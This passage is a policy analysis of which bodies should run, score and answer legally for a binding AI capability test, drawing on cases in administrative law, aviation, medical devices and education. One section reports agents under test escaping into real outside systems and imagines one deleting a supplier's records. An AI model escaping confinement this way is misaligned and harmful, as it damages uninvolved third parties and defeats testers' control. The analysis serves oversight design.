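Suppose a law forbids the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, and a company's new model scores 42. The company cancels its launch. Three months later someone discovers that the scoring program for one long task had been accepting unfinished work, and the corrected horizon is 37 hours. The company has lost three months of sales on a model it was entitled to release, during which, at the current pace, the frontier horizon has risen by almost 80%.

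| Custodian | Whose decision stopped the release | Where the company can challenge it | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator in-house | The regulator | The regulator's own courts | The company |
| Contractor | The regulator, if an official adopted the score | The same courts, in a case against the regulator | The company, though the regulator may have a contract claim of its own |
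| Standards body | The regulator that applied the standard | The same courts, in a case against the regulator or the act that adopted the standard | The company |
| Consortium | Each national regulator that adopted the score | Each country's courts separately | The company |

The last column hardly varies, because most legal systems will cancel a mistaken public decision much more readily than they will compensate anyone for it. The choice of custodian mainly affects how easily the company can find the responsible body and get the score corrected.

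### When the regulator ran the test

In the United States, the company could sue the agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency cannot adequately explain. Judges tend to defer to agencies on difficult technical questions, but a scoring program that accepts unfinished work is a plain mistake. The act doesn't provide damages, so the company would have to seek them under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence suits against the government but exempts discretionary choices.

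The exemption is broad. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed 123 people in 1973, the airline and victims' families sued the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for certifying the aircraft without inspecting the part where the fire began. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that the FAA had discretion to rely on spot checks, so the government was immune. Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because the family alleged that officials had licensed it without the test data required by the rules. A legislature that wants a custodian to be liable for carelessness should therefore write specific duties into the law, such as having a second person check every scoring program. Even then, a company claiming only lost profits would face other obstacles.

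A European merger case offers a closer parallel. In 2013 the European Commission stopped UPS from buying TNT, a rival delivery company, relying partly on a statistical model of future prices. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2017 because the Commission had changed the model without showing UPS the final version. By then FedEx had bought TNT. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, but the court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS had not proved that the error caused its loss. Whether a company could likewise insist on seeing secret tasks is an open legal question.

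Four years is far too long for a dispute about an AI model. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving companies a set period to contest a finding. A panel of qualified evaluators who had no part in the original test would then review the finding, and the record would show any disagreement that remained. A reserved part of the industry fund would pay the panel. They take the idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm. A panel could reread the logs of a disputed task in days. If the company in the example had known which task to dispute, it would probably have had its correction within a couple of weeks.

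A statute could also promise a fixed daily payment for wrongful delay. The money should come from a general fund, because a custodian that had to pay from its own budget when it was too strict, but not when it was too lenient, would soon become lenient.

### What an American contractor may decide

If a contractor ran the faulty test, the company's case depends on whether the contractor only measured the horizon or, in effect, decided that the model was illegal.

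In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the firms they would bind. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940. A verifier whose score barred a release without any official's approval would be uncomfortably close to the producers in *Carter*, but requiring an official to adopt the score first would make the arrangement more like the one the Court upheld.

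An evaluator's self-interest may matter more than its private status. The Reason Foundation's brief on a later case, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, argues that the real objection comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars self-interested parties, public or private, from regulating others. A federal appeals court applied that reasoning in 2016 to Amtrak, the government-backed passenger railroad, because Congress had given it a role in setting standards for the freight railroads it competes with for track. On this view, a nonprofit evaluator would be fairly safe, but a consortium in which developers helped score their competitors' models would not.

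A separate limit applies when agencies delegate their own powers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks competitors could rent, and it left much of that decision to state commissions. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, ruled this unlawful in *US Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). It held that an agency can normally delegate to its own staff, but can delegate to outsiders, "private or sovereign", only if Congress has authorized it. When outsiders decide, it is harder to tell who is accountable, and they may pursue their own aims. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with bringing order to law he had found confusing as a law clerk.

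The D.C. Circuit left agencies three ways to use outsiders, who can gather facts, give advice, or make a decision that the agency reasonably treats as a condition for its own approval. In one earlier case, a contractor surveyed treatment centers and reported to a federal agency, which kept the final say on certification. In another, a federal board let actuaries qualify by passing a private society's exam.

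In the telephone case, the FCC called the state commissions fact finders. The judges disagreed because the commissions chose how to define each market and how to apply a general standard to it. A contractor measuring a time horizon would have similar discretion if it decided run by run what counted as cheating, so it too would be doing more than finding facts. The horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice. The agency should therefore set the cheating rule itself before testing starts. The court also objected that the FCC had handed over "almost the entire determination" of whether a legal requirement was met. That objection is harder to avoid, because under a simple numerical limit the score is almost the entire determination. It would be safest for Congress to authorize the arrangement expressly and to require an official to adopt each score.

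### When approval is a formality

Telephone companies in the United States pay a percentage of certain revenues into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools and hospitals. A private nonprofit company adds up their revenue forecasts and estimates the fund's costs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews the figures, sets and publishes the percentage, and then has 14 days to change it. Opponents argued that the FCC had given away its power and was approving the company's numbers without real scrutiny.

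The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It held that how often the agency revises the figures doesn't matter, as long as none can take effect without its approval, "regardless of how freely given". Changes might be rare because, for example, the two sides settle their differences informally beforehand. The Court also relied on the FCC's wider control over the company. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear, and anyone it wrongs can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. A contract for running a task suite could use almost the same terms, although control over the board and budget would be a problem for an evaluator that wants to stay independent of government.

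In the United States, a contractor may measure while an official decides, and the Constitution doesn't require the official ever to reject the contractor's result. Ordinary administrative law is more demanding. If the company in the example sued, the agency would have to explain why it believed the 42-hour figure, which would be hard if the official had simply signed the contractor's letter.

Procurement policy also reserves "inherently governmental" functions for public employees. These are functions closely tied to the public interest, such as deciding policy or binding the government to a course of action. White House guidance from 2011 lets contractors develop options and exercise some judgment where an official can override them, and directs agencies to keep enough staff to do so. The draft Great American AI Act would have required each temporary fellow, consultant or contractor to sign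 a certificate promising not to perform such functions before doing AI work for an agency, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The agency's head would have signed it too.

### Meroni and the short-selling ban

EU judges took a stricter view of formal approval in another case involving steel and a levy. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy it was charged. The High Authority admitted that it had adopted the two bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The Court of Justice treated this as a real transfer of power and annulled the High Authority's decision in 1958. The Court held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not a wide discretion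 that amounted to making policy.

The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the legislation set precise conditions for using it and the courts could review each ban. But that judgment concerned a public agency using powers granted by the EU's legislature, so a private evaluator can rely on it only to a limited extent.

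Under these rulings, the Commission could probably rely on an outside team's score if the law fixed the success rate, the formula and the treatment of cheated runs, and if the AI Office could check the result. If the AI Office could only copy the team's score, it would be in the High Authority's position. The company would also need to sue the right body. After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission's endorsement of the rescue plan could be challenged, but the plan itself, drawn up by a specialist EU agency, could not. By the same logic, a company that sued the evaluator instead of the Commission could lose before the court examined the faulty task.

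### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a regulator that kept its legal power to decide but lost the knowledge it needed to use it. Boeing employees do much of the checking of Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose these employees itself, subject to FAA oversight. By the time of the MAX there were about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. Early in the project the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to them, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

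The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. In Boeing's early safety assessment, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It did not update the assessment it had given the FAA, and key FAA specialists did not know about the change when the agency certified the aircraft in March 2017. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

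Pressure on the people doing the checks was part of the problem. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and responded said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Most of that went to airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families. The discretion that the Supreme Court had recognized in the Varig case largely protected the FAA.

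The 0.6-degree figure could easily have a counterpart in AI testing, even though an independent contractor is a safer choice than the manufacturer's own staff. A regulator might approve a test method in January and sign a score in June without knowing that the contractor had changed the scaffold in April. Such a change can lower scores, as METR's switch of testing platform did. The contractor should have to report every such change in writing, and the regulator's own engineers should rerun a sample of tasks before the regulator signs a score.

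Congress drew similar conclusions for aviation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and must review the assumptions behind a critical design feature before it delegates the checking. Both rules depend on the regulator having enough experts of its own.

### When a dangerous model passes

A flawed task can also make a model's measured horizon too low. Suppose the company in the example releases a model that should have scored 45 hours, and the model causes serious harm. The people harmed would probably sue the company first, but might sue the tester if the company had no money left.

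The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while its paperwork described an approved gel. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system for the certificate that EU law required. After PIP became insolvent, Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

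The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a product might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect the final users, but left each country's law to decide whether those users could claim damages.

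National courts disagreed both before and after the ruling. A French court had found TÜV liable in 2013, while every German court that considered the question had found it not liable, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Schmitt lost her German case later in 2017. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports, citing the women's lawyers, that a French appeals court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each.

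Even the meaning of the French rulings was disputed. On 25 May 2023 France's highest civil court ruled on four appeals. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the judges had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the court had overturned all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the case to another court in Lyon. The company also pointed out that criminal courts had found that it was a victim of PIP's fraud.

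One reason for the partial reversal was that the Cour de cassation (2023) found the lower court's dates contradictory. The lower court had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, but had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed inconsistent records in November 2004. In 2024 the Cour de cassation ruled that a certifier can be liable where it should have made surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

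An AI tester's equivalent of an inconsistent delivery record might be a model that does suspiciously badly on one group of tasks or behaves differently from the version on sale. A statute should say what the tester must do about such signs. Otherwise judges will decide this case by case, and TÜV's cases were still going on more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

Damages can also far exceed an evaluator's means. At the average French award, 20,000 successful claimants would be owed about €330 million. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay that and would have trouble finding an insurer. This is the best argument for the immunity in the draft Great American AI Act, which would have protected licensed verifiers from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Kalkar and colleagues note an exception for willful misconduct. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's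 *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the draft would have kept ordinary product liability claims, so victims could still have sued the developer. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

The immunity seems too broad, because it would cover a verifier that was merely careless. A verifier hired by the developer already has a reason to be lenient, and the risk of a lawsuit is one of the few reasons it has to be strict. A cap on damages and compulsory insurance would preserve some of that incentive without bankrupting small evaluators. The immunity probably wouldn't affect the company that lost three months of sales, because the test caused its loss, not the model.

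### Suing a standards body or a consortium

If a standards committee wrote the faulty task, or the rule that allowed it, the company would still normally sue the regulator that applied the standard. It might also be able to challenge the standard itself. In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law, but the court did not say whether it could strike one down. The company would probably be safer challenging the Commission's decision to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

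A later case concerned a test method written into law. EU rules limit the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke, as measured by methods in ISO standards. A Dutch youth anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods gave readings that were too low, because smokers' fingers cover tiny filter holes that the testing machine leaves open. In 2022 the Court upheld the law's reference to the ISO methods. It added that standards the EU had not published could not bind the general public, but could bind companies that had access to them through national standards bodies. The ruling would support a method standard that developers can buy and read, but would give much less support to one that also contained secret tasks.

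When a US federal regulation adopts a private standard, it adopts one particular edition, and later revisions have no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. If the regulation adopted the tasks themselves, the agency would have to amend it for every new suite, about once a year. The agency could avoid this by adopting only the method and approving each suite in a separate decision, which the company could challenge.

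Standards bodies can also face claims from injured people. A teenager who was paralyzed in a dive won a verdict against the swimming-pool trade association whose standard had allowed that type of diving board on that type of pool. An appeals court in Washington State upheld the verdict in 2000. Other American courts have rejected such claims.

With an international consortium, the hardest part is working out whom to sue. If a Japanese institute wrote the faulty task, a British one ran it and the US regulator adopted the score, the company could sue the US regulator in an American court. Under the telephone ruling, foreign institutes count as outsiders too, so the American official would again have to make the decision. But courts in one country could set the score aside while courts in another upheld it. A court also could not easily order a foreign institute to hand over its logs, so the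 founding agreement should require members to supply them.

Governments could instead set up the consortium as an international organization with its own legal personality. American courts traditionally gave these bodies near-total immunity. That changed with *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), in which Indian fishermen and farmers sued the World Bank's private lending arm over a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance. The Supreme Court held that international organizations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over their commercial activities. The fishermen and farmers still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

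Scoring a model for a regulator doesn't look much like a commercial activity, and a founding treaty could grant full immunity in any case. Governments would then have to offer an alternative to the courts. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an international organization's immunity partly because the claimants had another reasonable way to pursue their complaint. For a consortium, the alternative could be a standing claims panel with the power to correct scores, and ideally a fund to pay for proven losses.

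### When the test itself does the damage

In several incidents in 2026, including one involving the UK AI Security Institute, agents that were supposed to be confined to tests reached real computer systems belonging to people outside the tests. Ziosi and colleagues expect cases of unauthorized access by AI models to become more frequent and serious as capabilities improve. A suite that uses weeks-long tasks to measure how well agents carry out cyberattacks will give them plenty of time to find a way out of the test environment.

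Suppose an agent under test enters a hospital supplier's network and deletes its order records. Computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain generally require that a person meant to gain access without permission. An agent isn't a legal person, and testers who believed they had isolated it had no such intent, so a prosecution seems unlikely unless they knew the isolation was incomplete. The supplier would have to rely mainly on a negligence claim and prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care.

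If an agent escapes during a test and does harm, the blame could fall on the tester, who normally builds the test environment and decides whether it connects to the internet. The agent's developer might share the blame if it had concealed earlier escapes. But testers often ask developers to switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, and a developer that agreed would say that the tester had accepted the risk. There seems to be no settled case law on how to divide the damages.

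The supplier's chances also depend on who the custodian is. A private evaluator has no general immunity, but may have too little money to pay. It might also argue that it was following the government's instructions, a defence that can protect American contractors if they followed them properly. If a US agency ran the test, the claim would depend on whether its staff broke a specific rule or made a discretionary choice. A binding rule that tests must run on machines whose only connection to outside networks is the link to the model would make the test safer. Under the Berkovitz ruling, it would also give a victim a much better claim if staff ignored it.

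Victims have the least legal recourse when a test is run from abroad. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a Maryland man's suit alleging that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. Foreign governments lose their immunity for such wrongs only if the entire wrong took place in the United States, and the court held that part of this one took place abroad. An American supplier harmed by a foreign institute's test could have its suit dismissed for the same reason and might have to sue in the institute's own country.

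The verifier immunity in the draft Great American AI Act could make matters worse, because a verifier's lawyers could argue that losses from an audited model include damage the model did during the audit. Any such clause should exclude harm from the test itself, because the tester controls how the model is confined and the victim never agreed to take part.

A binding-suite law could go further and make the custodian pay for such damage without proof of fault, then let it recover part of the cost from a developer that had hidden what it knew about the model. The government would have to cover whatever a small custodian could not pay. Some US agencies can already promise to cover their contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, under a power that dates from the Cold War.

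## Can the custodian's jobs be divided among several bodies?

METR has experience writing long tasks, and the European Commission has the power to demand access to models. A law could use both, since other industries often let separate organizations write a test, run it and judge the result. Two studies have tried to work out how to divide these jobs.

### Two frameworks for choosing testers

Stein and colleagues compared the EU's auditing regime for large online platforms with eight American regimes, including those for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it, then looked for features of the industry that might explain the answers.

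Four of these features make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risk is, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also considered the size and concentration of the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much the public cares. They rated each feature low, medium or high, using rough proxies such as salaries for the rarity of skills and Google News results for public interest. Auditors differ in independence, resources, competence and access.

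Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. In aviation, the government helps develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. A government first considers how critical an audit is, and keeps critical ones for itself or an auditor it appoints. It then considers efficiency, meaning who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could get them quickly. Private firms are better suited to large numbers of audits that involve little sensitive information. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

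They assume that a regime works better when the auditor suits the industry. This is reasonable, but they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. The aviation regime is among those with the most government involvement, and it certified the 737 MAX. They also had trouble placing AI. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, the nine industries average between 1.43 (accounting and radio devices) and 2.66 (nuclear cybersecurity), while AI could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Two readers who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore follow the same procedure and choose quite different auditors.

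*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, covers only who should write the tests. A government institute could write them alone, work jointly with experts under contract, or give grants to outside groups, or AI companies could write the tests themselves. The paper lists eight criteria for choosing among these options, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the material is classified, how urgent the test is, and whether the test's writer has good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: access to models, cost, technical skill, and how easily officials could verify that the finished test works.

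Thurnherr and colleagues would have the government rule out candidates who cannot do the work, then choose among the rest by speed and independence. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, officials must ask whether they themselves would notice a bad test, and how soon. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep a test for detailed bioweapons instructions inside government. For cyber tests that need only ordinary queries to a model, they would have the government fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to write some tests too.

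### The frameworks applied to the seven jobs

Neither study discusses a time-horizon law, so the entries below extend their reasoning to one.

| Job | Stein and colleagues | Thurnherr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Public body with outside experts | Government with contracted experts, or alone for classified tasks |
| Human baselining | Private firms, under public oversight | Outside groups, if officials can check their records |
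| Storage | Public body, where content is sensitive | Public body, for classified tasks |
| Running | Public body or its appointee for dangerous tasks, private firms for the rest | Not covered |
| Scoring | Same as running | Not covered |
| Renewal | Same as design | Whoever is quickest, if the need is urgent |
| Disputes | Not covered | Not covered |

Both papers propose keeping dangerous content inside government and bringing in outsiders to help write the tasks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent proposals would be, because three of the five people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on the later one, which adapts its framework. Thurnherr and colleagues' option of having companies write tests would not work for a private suite.

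Deciding who should run the test is harder. Stein and colleagues would let private firms run ordinary benchmarks, but want public bodies involved where testers build extensive tooling (a scaffold) around a model to draw out its abilities. A time-horizon test fits both descriptions, since a program marks most of the tasks but the result depends heavily on the scaffold.

The number of tests is probably not enough reason to choose private firms. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a leading lab releases a model about every two months on average, so five developers would release about 30 a year. At two weeks per test, that is 60 weeks of work, which two teams could manage if the releases were reasonably spread out. A law that also covered smaller developers would need more testers.

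Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that writing, running and interpreting a test can be hard to separate, because whoever interprets a score may need to know a lot about how the test was built. Each division of the work therefore adds a handover where knowledge can be lost. The organizations that run one American school test have managed such handovers for decades.

### A board, an agency and its contractors

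The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Several bodies share the work, according to *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026* (2025), by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). The National Assessment Governing Board, a bipartisan group that includes governors, legislators and teachers, sets policy and decides what each test should cover. NCES, part of the Education Department, runs the program and by law must do so through grants, contracts or similar agreements. Educational Testing Service develops the questions and analyzes the results, Westat selects the schools and manages the testing, and Pearson scores the answers.

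The contractor first writes more questions than the test needs. Its own reviewers check them, and small groups of pupils try out some of the harder or more unusual ones. A standing committee of teachers and subject experts then reviews the questions, and state officials sometimes do too. After the agency and the board approve the questions, a national sample of pupils takes a pilot version. The committee, the agency and the board then review the questions again. The company that writes the questions does not give them final approval or score the answers.

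For 2026, NCES planned to move the test onto schools' own computers but keep some eligible schools on devices it supplied. It could then separate the effect of the new equipment from differences between schools. A custodian that changed its testing platform could do something similar by randomly assigning runs to the old and new platforms for one round of testing.

NAEP's largest security breach in its first 32 years came in 2001, when a Minnesota citizens' group that opposed federal involvement in schools posted questions from a test booklet on its website. Officials said the test was still valid (Hoff and Galley, *NAEP Security Breached By Posting on Web Site*, 2001). That is a fairly good record for a test that an estimated 400,000 or so pupils now take in an average year (National Academies, *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP*, 2022). But NAEP gives no scores for individual pupils or schools,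 so nobody has much reason to cheat or sue, which makes it a better precedent for dividing the work than for handling disputes.

### The staff cuts of 2025

NCES had 104 staff in January 2025 and 12 a year later, according to GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit office. At the lowest point it had three. The Education Department also ended 108 contracts at the center's parent institute without consulting the institute's acting director, and later had to reinstate some of them. The department had decided that the whole institute needed only 20 people, but could produce no analysis to support that number. The institute later hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) adds that NCES had no commissioner from late February to early July.

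Grim, Snyder and Arora (2026), in *No One to Hand It To*, surveyed 71 former NCES employees. More than two-thirds said they had knowledge that at most two colleagues at the center shared. The department gave them ten days before cutting off their access. They then spent a median of 133 days on paid leave, forbidden to do their jobs, and many had no successor to brief. The survey comes from a nonprofit that employs several former NCES staff, some of whom answered it, so they may have had reason to stress how much the center had lost. The ten-day limit, however, is in the department's own guidance.

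Testing continued, but *‘At what point does it break?’* (Martin and Guaglianone, 2025) reports that the center lost all but one of its psychometricians, the specialists who make sure questions are fair and accurate. The governing board, which has its own budget and staff, lent it five people with experience in testing and managing contracts. Three sets of results were delayed from the summer to September. The board also cancelled more than a dozen tests planned for the next seven years, citing costs.

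So a second body with some expertise of its own was useful in an emergency. The contractors could not replace the agency, because somebody in government still had to tell them what to do and judge whether they had done it. Spreading the work among several companies also did not protect it from a department that could end all their contracts.

NAEP could also get through a bad year on work it had already done. KQED, a public broadcaster, quotes the board's vice-chair, Marty West, as saying that preparation for the 2026 tests had begun as much as five years earlier. A task suite, however, wears out so quickly that a custodian that lost its staff in March might have nothing usable by the following spring.

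### Three ways to divide the work

In the first column below, an agency owns tasks that several contractors write. In the second, licensed verifiers run tasks that the agency has built. In the third, five national institutes each hold a share of the suite.

| Job | Agency with several contractors | Licensed verifiers with agency tasks | National institutes with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Agency sets the specification, contractors write the tasks | Agency | Institutes agree on a specification, and each writes a fifth of the tasks |
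| Human baselining | A contractor that writes no tasks | A contractor that runs no tests | Each institute, for its own share |
| Storage | Agency | Agency | Each institute, for its own share |
| Running | Agency | Verifiers, on the agency's machines | Each institute runs its share on every model |
| Scoring | Agency | Verifiers, with the agency repeating a sample | Each institute, with another checking a sample |
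| Renewal | Contractors, on overlapping contracts | Agency | One share replaced about every ten weeks |
| Disputes | Independent panel | Verifiers that had no part in the test | Joint panel, whose findings national regulators adopt |

An agency with several contractors depends most on its check of each finished task. Before the agency accepts a task, staff who have never seen it should reproduce the contractor's reported result on an open-weight model. If this check fails, it will probably be because the agency has lost the staff who can do it and accepts tasks without checking them, as NCES might have done in 2025. A fall in rejections would be one sign of this, but it could also mean the contractors were improving. An outside inspector could test the agency more reliably by having contractors plant faults in, say, five of forty deliveries. An agency that missed three of the five would not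 be fit to run the suite.

If licensed verifiers run the tests, the agency has to give them the tasks each time and gets the logs back afterward. Keeping the work on the agency's machines limits what a verifier can copy, though its staff still see the tasks. The likely failure is that a verifier puts too little effort into preparing a model, to please its developer. A cluster of horizons just under the threshold would be suspicious, like the pollution readings in Gujarat, but it wouldn't prove this, because developers might deliberately release models that fall just short. With about 30 models a year, few of them near the threshold, a cluster would also take a long time to show up. The agency would learn of the problem sooner if its repeat runs kept scoring higher than one verifier's.

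National institutes would hand over only lists of passes and failures, which a small joint office would combine into one horizon. Checking one another's work would be harder, because an institute that reads another's logs also sees the tasks. They could check only tasks that are about to retire, but they would then find mistakes late. The likely failure is that one institute's share of the tasks starts to give different results from the rest. If a share gives every model a longer horizon than the other shares do, its tasks are probably too easy. If it gives shorter horizons only to models from the institute's own country, favoritism is a more likely explanation. But a fifth of a suite the size of METR's version 1.1 would have only about six tasks of eight hours or more, and a margin of error more than twice as wide as the full suite's. The institutes would therefore probably need results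 from several models before accusing anyone.

### Scoring the candidates

The scores below are judgments from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). A high score for conflicts means few conflicts, and a high score for leaks means a low risk of leaks. The single contractor is an evaluation organization that does all seven jobs, and all ten members of the consortium hold the full suite.

The totals use two sets of weights, each adding up to ten. The enforcement weights suit a government that mainly wants accurate scores that will hold up in court. Technical capacity and legal accountability get a weight of three each, leaks get two, and conflicts and continuity get one each. The independence weights suit a government that mainly fears pressure from companies or politicians. Conflicts and continuity get three each, capacity and accountability get one each, and leaks still get two.

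| Custodian | Capacity | Conflicts | Continuity | Accountability | Leaks | Enforcement total | Independence total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator in-house | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 37 | 31 |
| Single contractor | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 31 | 25 |
| Standards body | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 23 | 25 |
| Consortium with full copies | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| Agency with several contractors | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 37 | 35 |
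| Licensed verifiers with agency tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 28 | 28 |
| National institutes with shares | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 27 | 33 |

The two arrangements that could hire METR or its peers to write tasks get a 4 for technical capacity. The in-house regulator gets a 3, because the British institute shows that a government can recruit a good team, but not that it can recruit one large enough for all seven jobs. The verifiers, who would rely on an agency's tasks, and the consortium, which could pool its members' best people, also get a 3. Standards committees have no record of building long agent tasks. Few of the national institutes have such a record, and under the shares arrangement each would have to build its own tasks.

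For conflicts of interest, the single contractor gets a 2 because of METR's free credits and OpenAI's control over the terms of its investigation. The standards body gets a 2 because it has company members. The regulator and the consortium get a 3 because of governments that promote their own AI industries. The verifiers would get less than 3 if developers chose and paid them directly. The agency with several contractors gets a 4 because the people who write the tasks don't score them, and the institutes with shares get a 4 because no country controls most of the result.

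Continuity scores are low throughout. The 2s reflect the American center's turnover of directors, Tennessee's succession of testing contractors and the United States' absence from the third international exercise. A standards body lasts but works slowly. The three divided arrangements could each replace a failed contractor, verifier or institute, but given NCES's experience, none should score above 3.

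A company can challenge a result most easily when the regulator runs its own test, and almost as easily when an agency runs tasks written by others. If a single contractor or a verifier produces the score, an official still has to adopt it. A standards body's secret tasks would be hard to fit into published law, and an international suite could be challenged in several countries' courts.

The in-house regulator and the institutes that each hold a share of the tasks both score 4 on leaks, because they would lose the same proportion of tasks on average. The arrangements that score 3 would let contractors or suppliers know some or all of the tasks. Several verifiers would see the whole suite, and keeping ten full copies would be even worse.

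Under enforcement weights, the regulator and the agency with several contractors tie for first. Under independence weights, the regulator drops to third, the institutes with shares rise from fifth to second, and the single contractor falls from third to joint fifth. The consortium with full copies comes last under both sets of weights.

Small differences in the totals mean little. If a reader lowered the continuity score of the agency with several contractors from 3 to 2 because of the 2025 cuts, the institutes with shares would lead by 33 to 32 under independence weights. The regulator would lead alone under enforcement weights, even though the same cuts would hurt the regulator at least as much.

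### The cost of coordination

People who prefer a single custodian can cite NAEP's spending. The National Academies estimated that management, planning, support and oversight took $50.3 million a year, or 28.7% of the budget. Similar work inside the other contracts might have added $12.5 million to $18.8 million, raising the share to 36–39%. The panel could not get detailed figures, but it blamed part of this on a structure that led to "predictable overlaps and inefficiencies", with everyone involved in one part of the program reviewing all the others. A single agency would have managers too, so the extra cost of dividing the work must be lower than these totals, though nobody seems to know by how much.

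The delay could matter more than the money. A NAEP question can go through eight stages: the contractor's review, a tryout, the expert committee, state review, approval, the pilot, a second look by the committee and final approval. If a custodian copied all eight and each took two weeks, the frontier horizon would double before the tasks were ready. The custodian would have to run several reviews at once and drop others, such as state review, which has no obvious counterpart here.

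Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work further than any of the three arrangements above, with separate bodies to set the rules, apply them, check the evaluators and handle the money. They treat an evaluator's findings as evidence for a regulator rather than a verdict. The separation is sensible, but they acknowledge that many of these bodies do not exist yet or have no mandate for the work. If a government waited for all of them, several generations of models could be released in the meantime.

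The objection about blame is partly right. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data from its own automated system. When the state's auditor asked for records, the agency could not supply complete, credible records in time, and this weakened later audits. A custodian could have the same problem if a verifier kept the logs of a disputed test.

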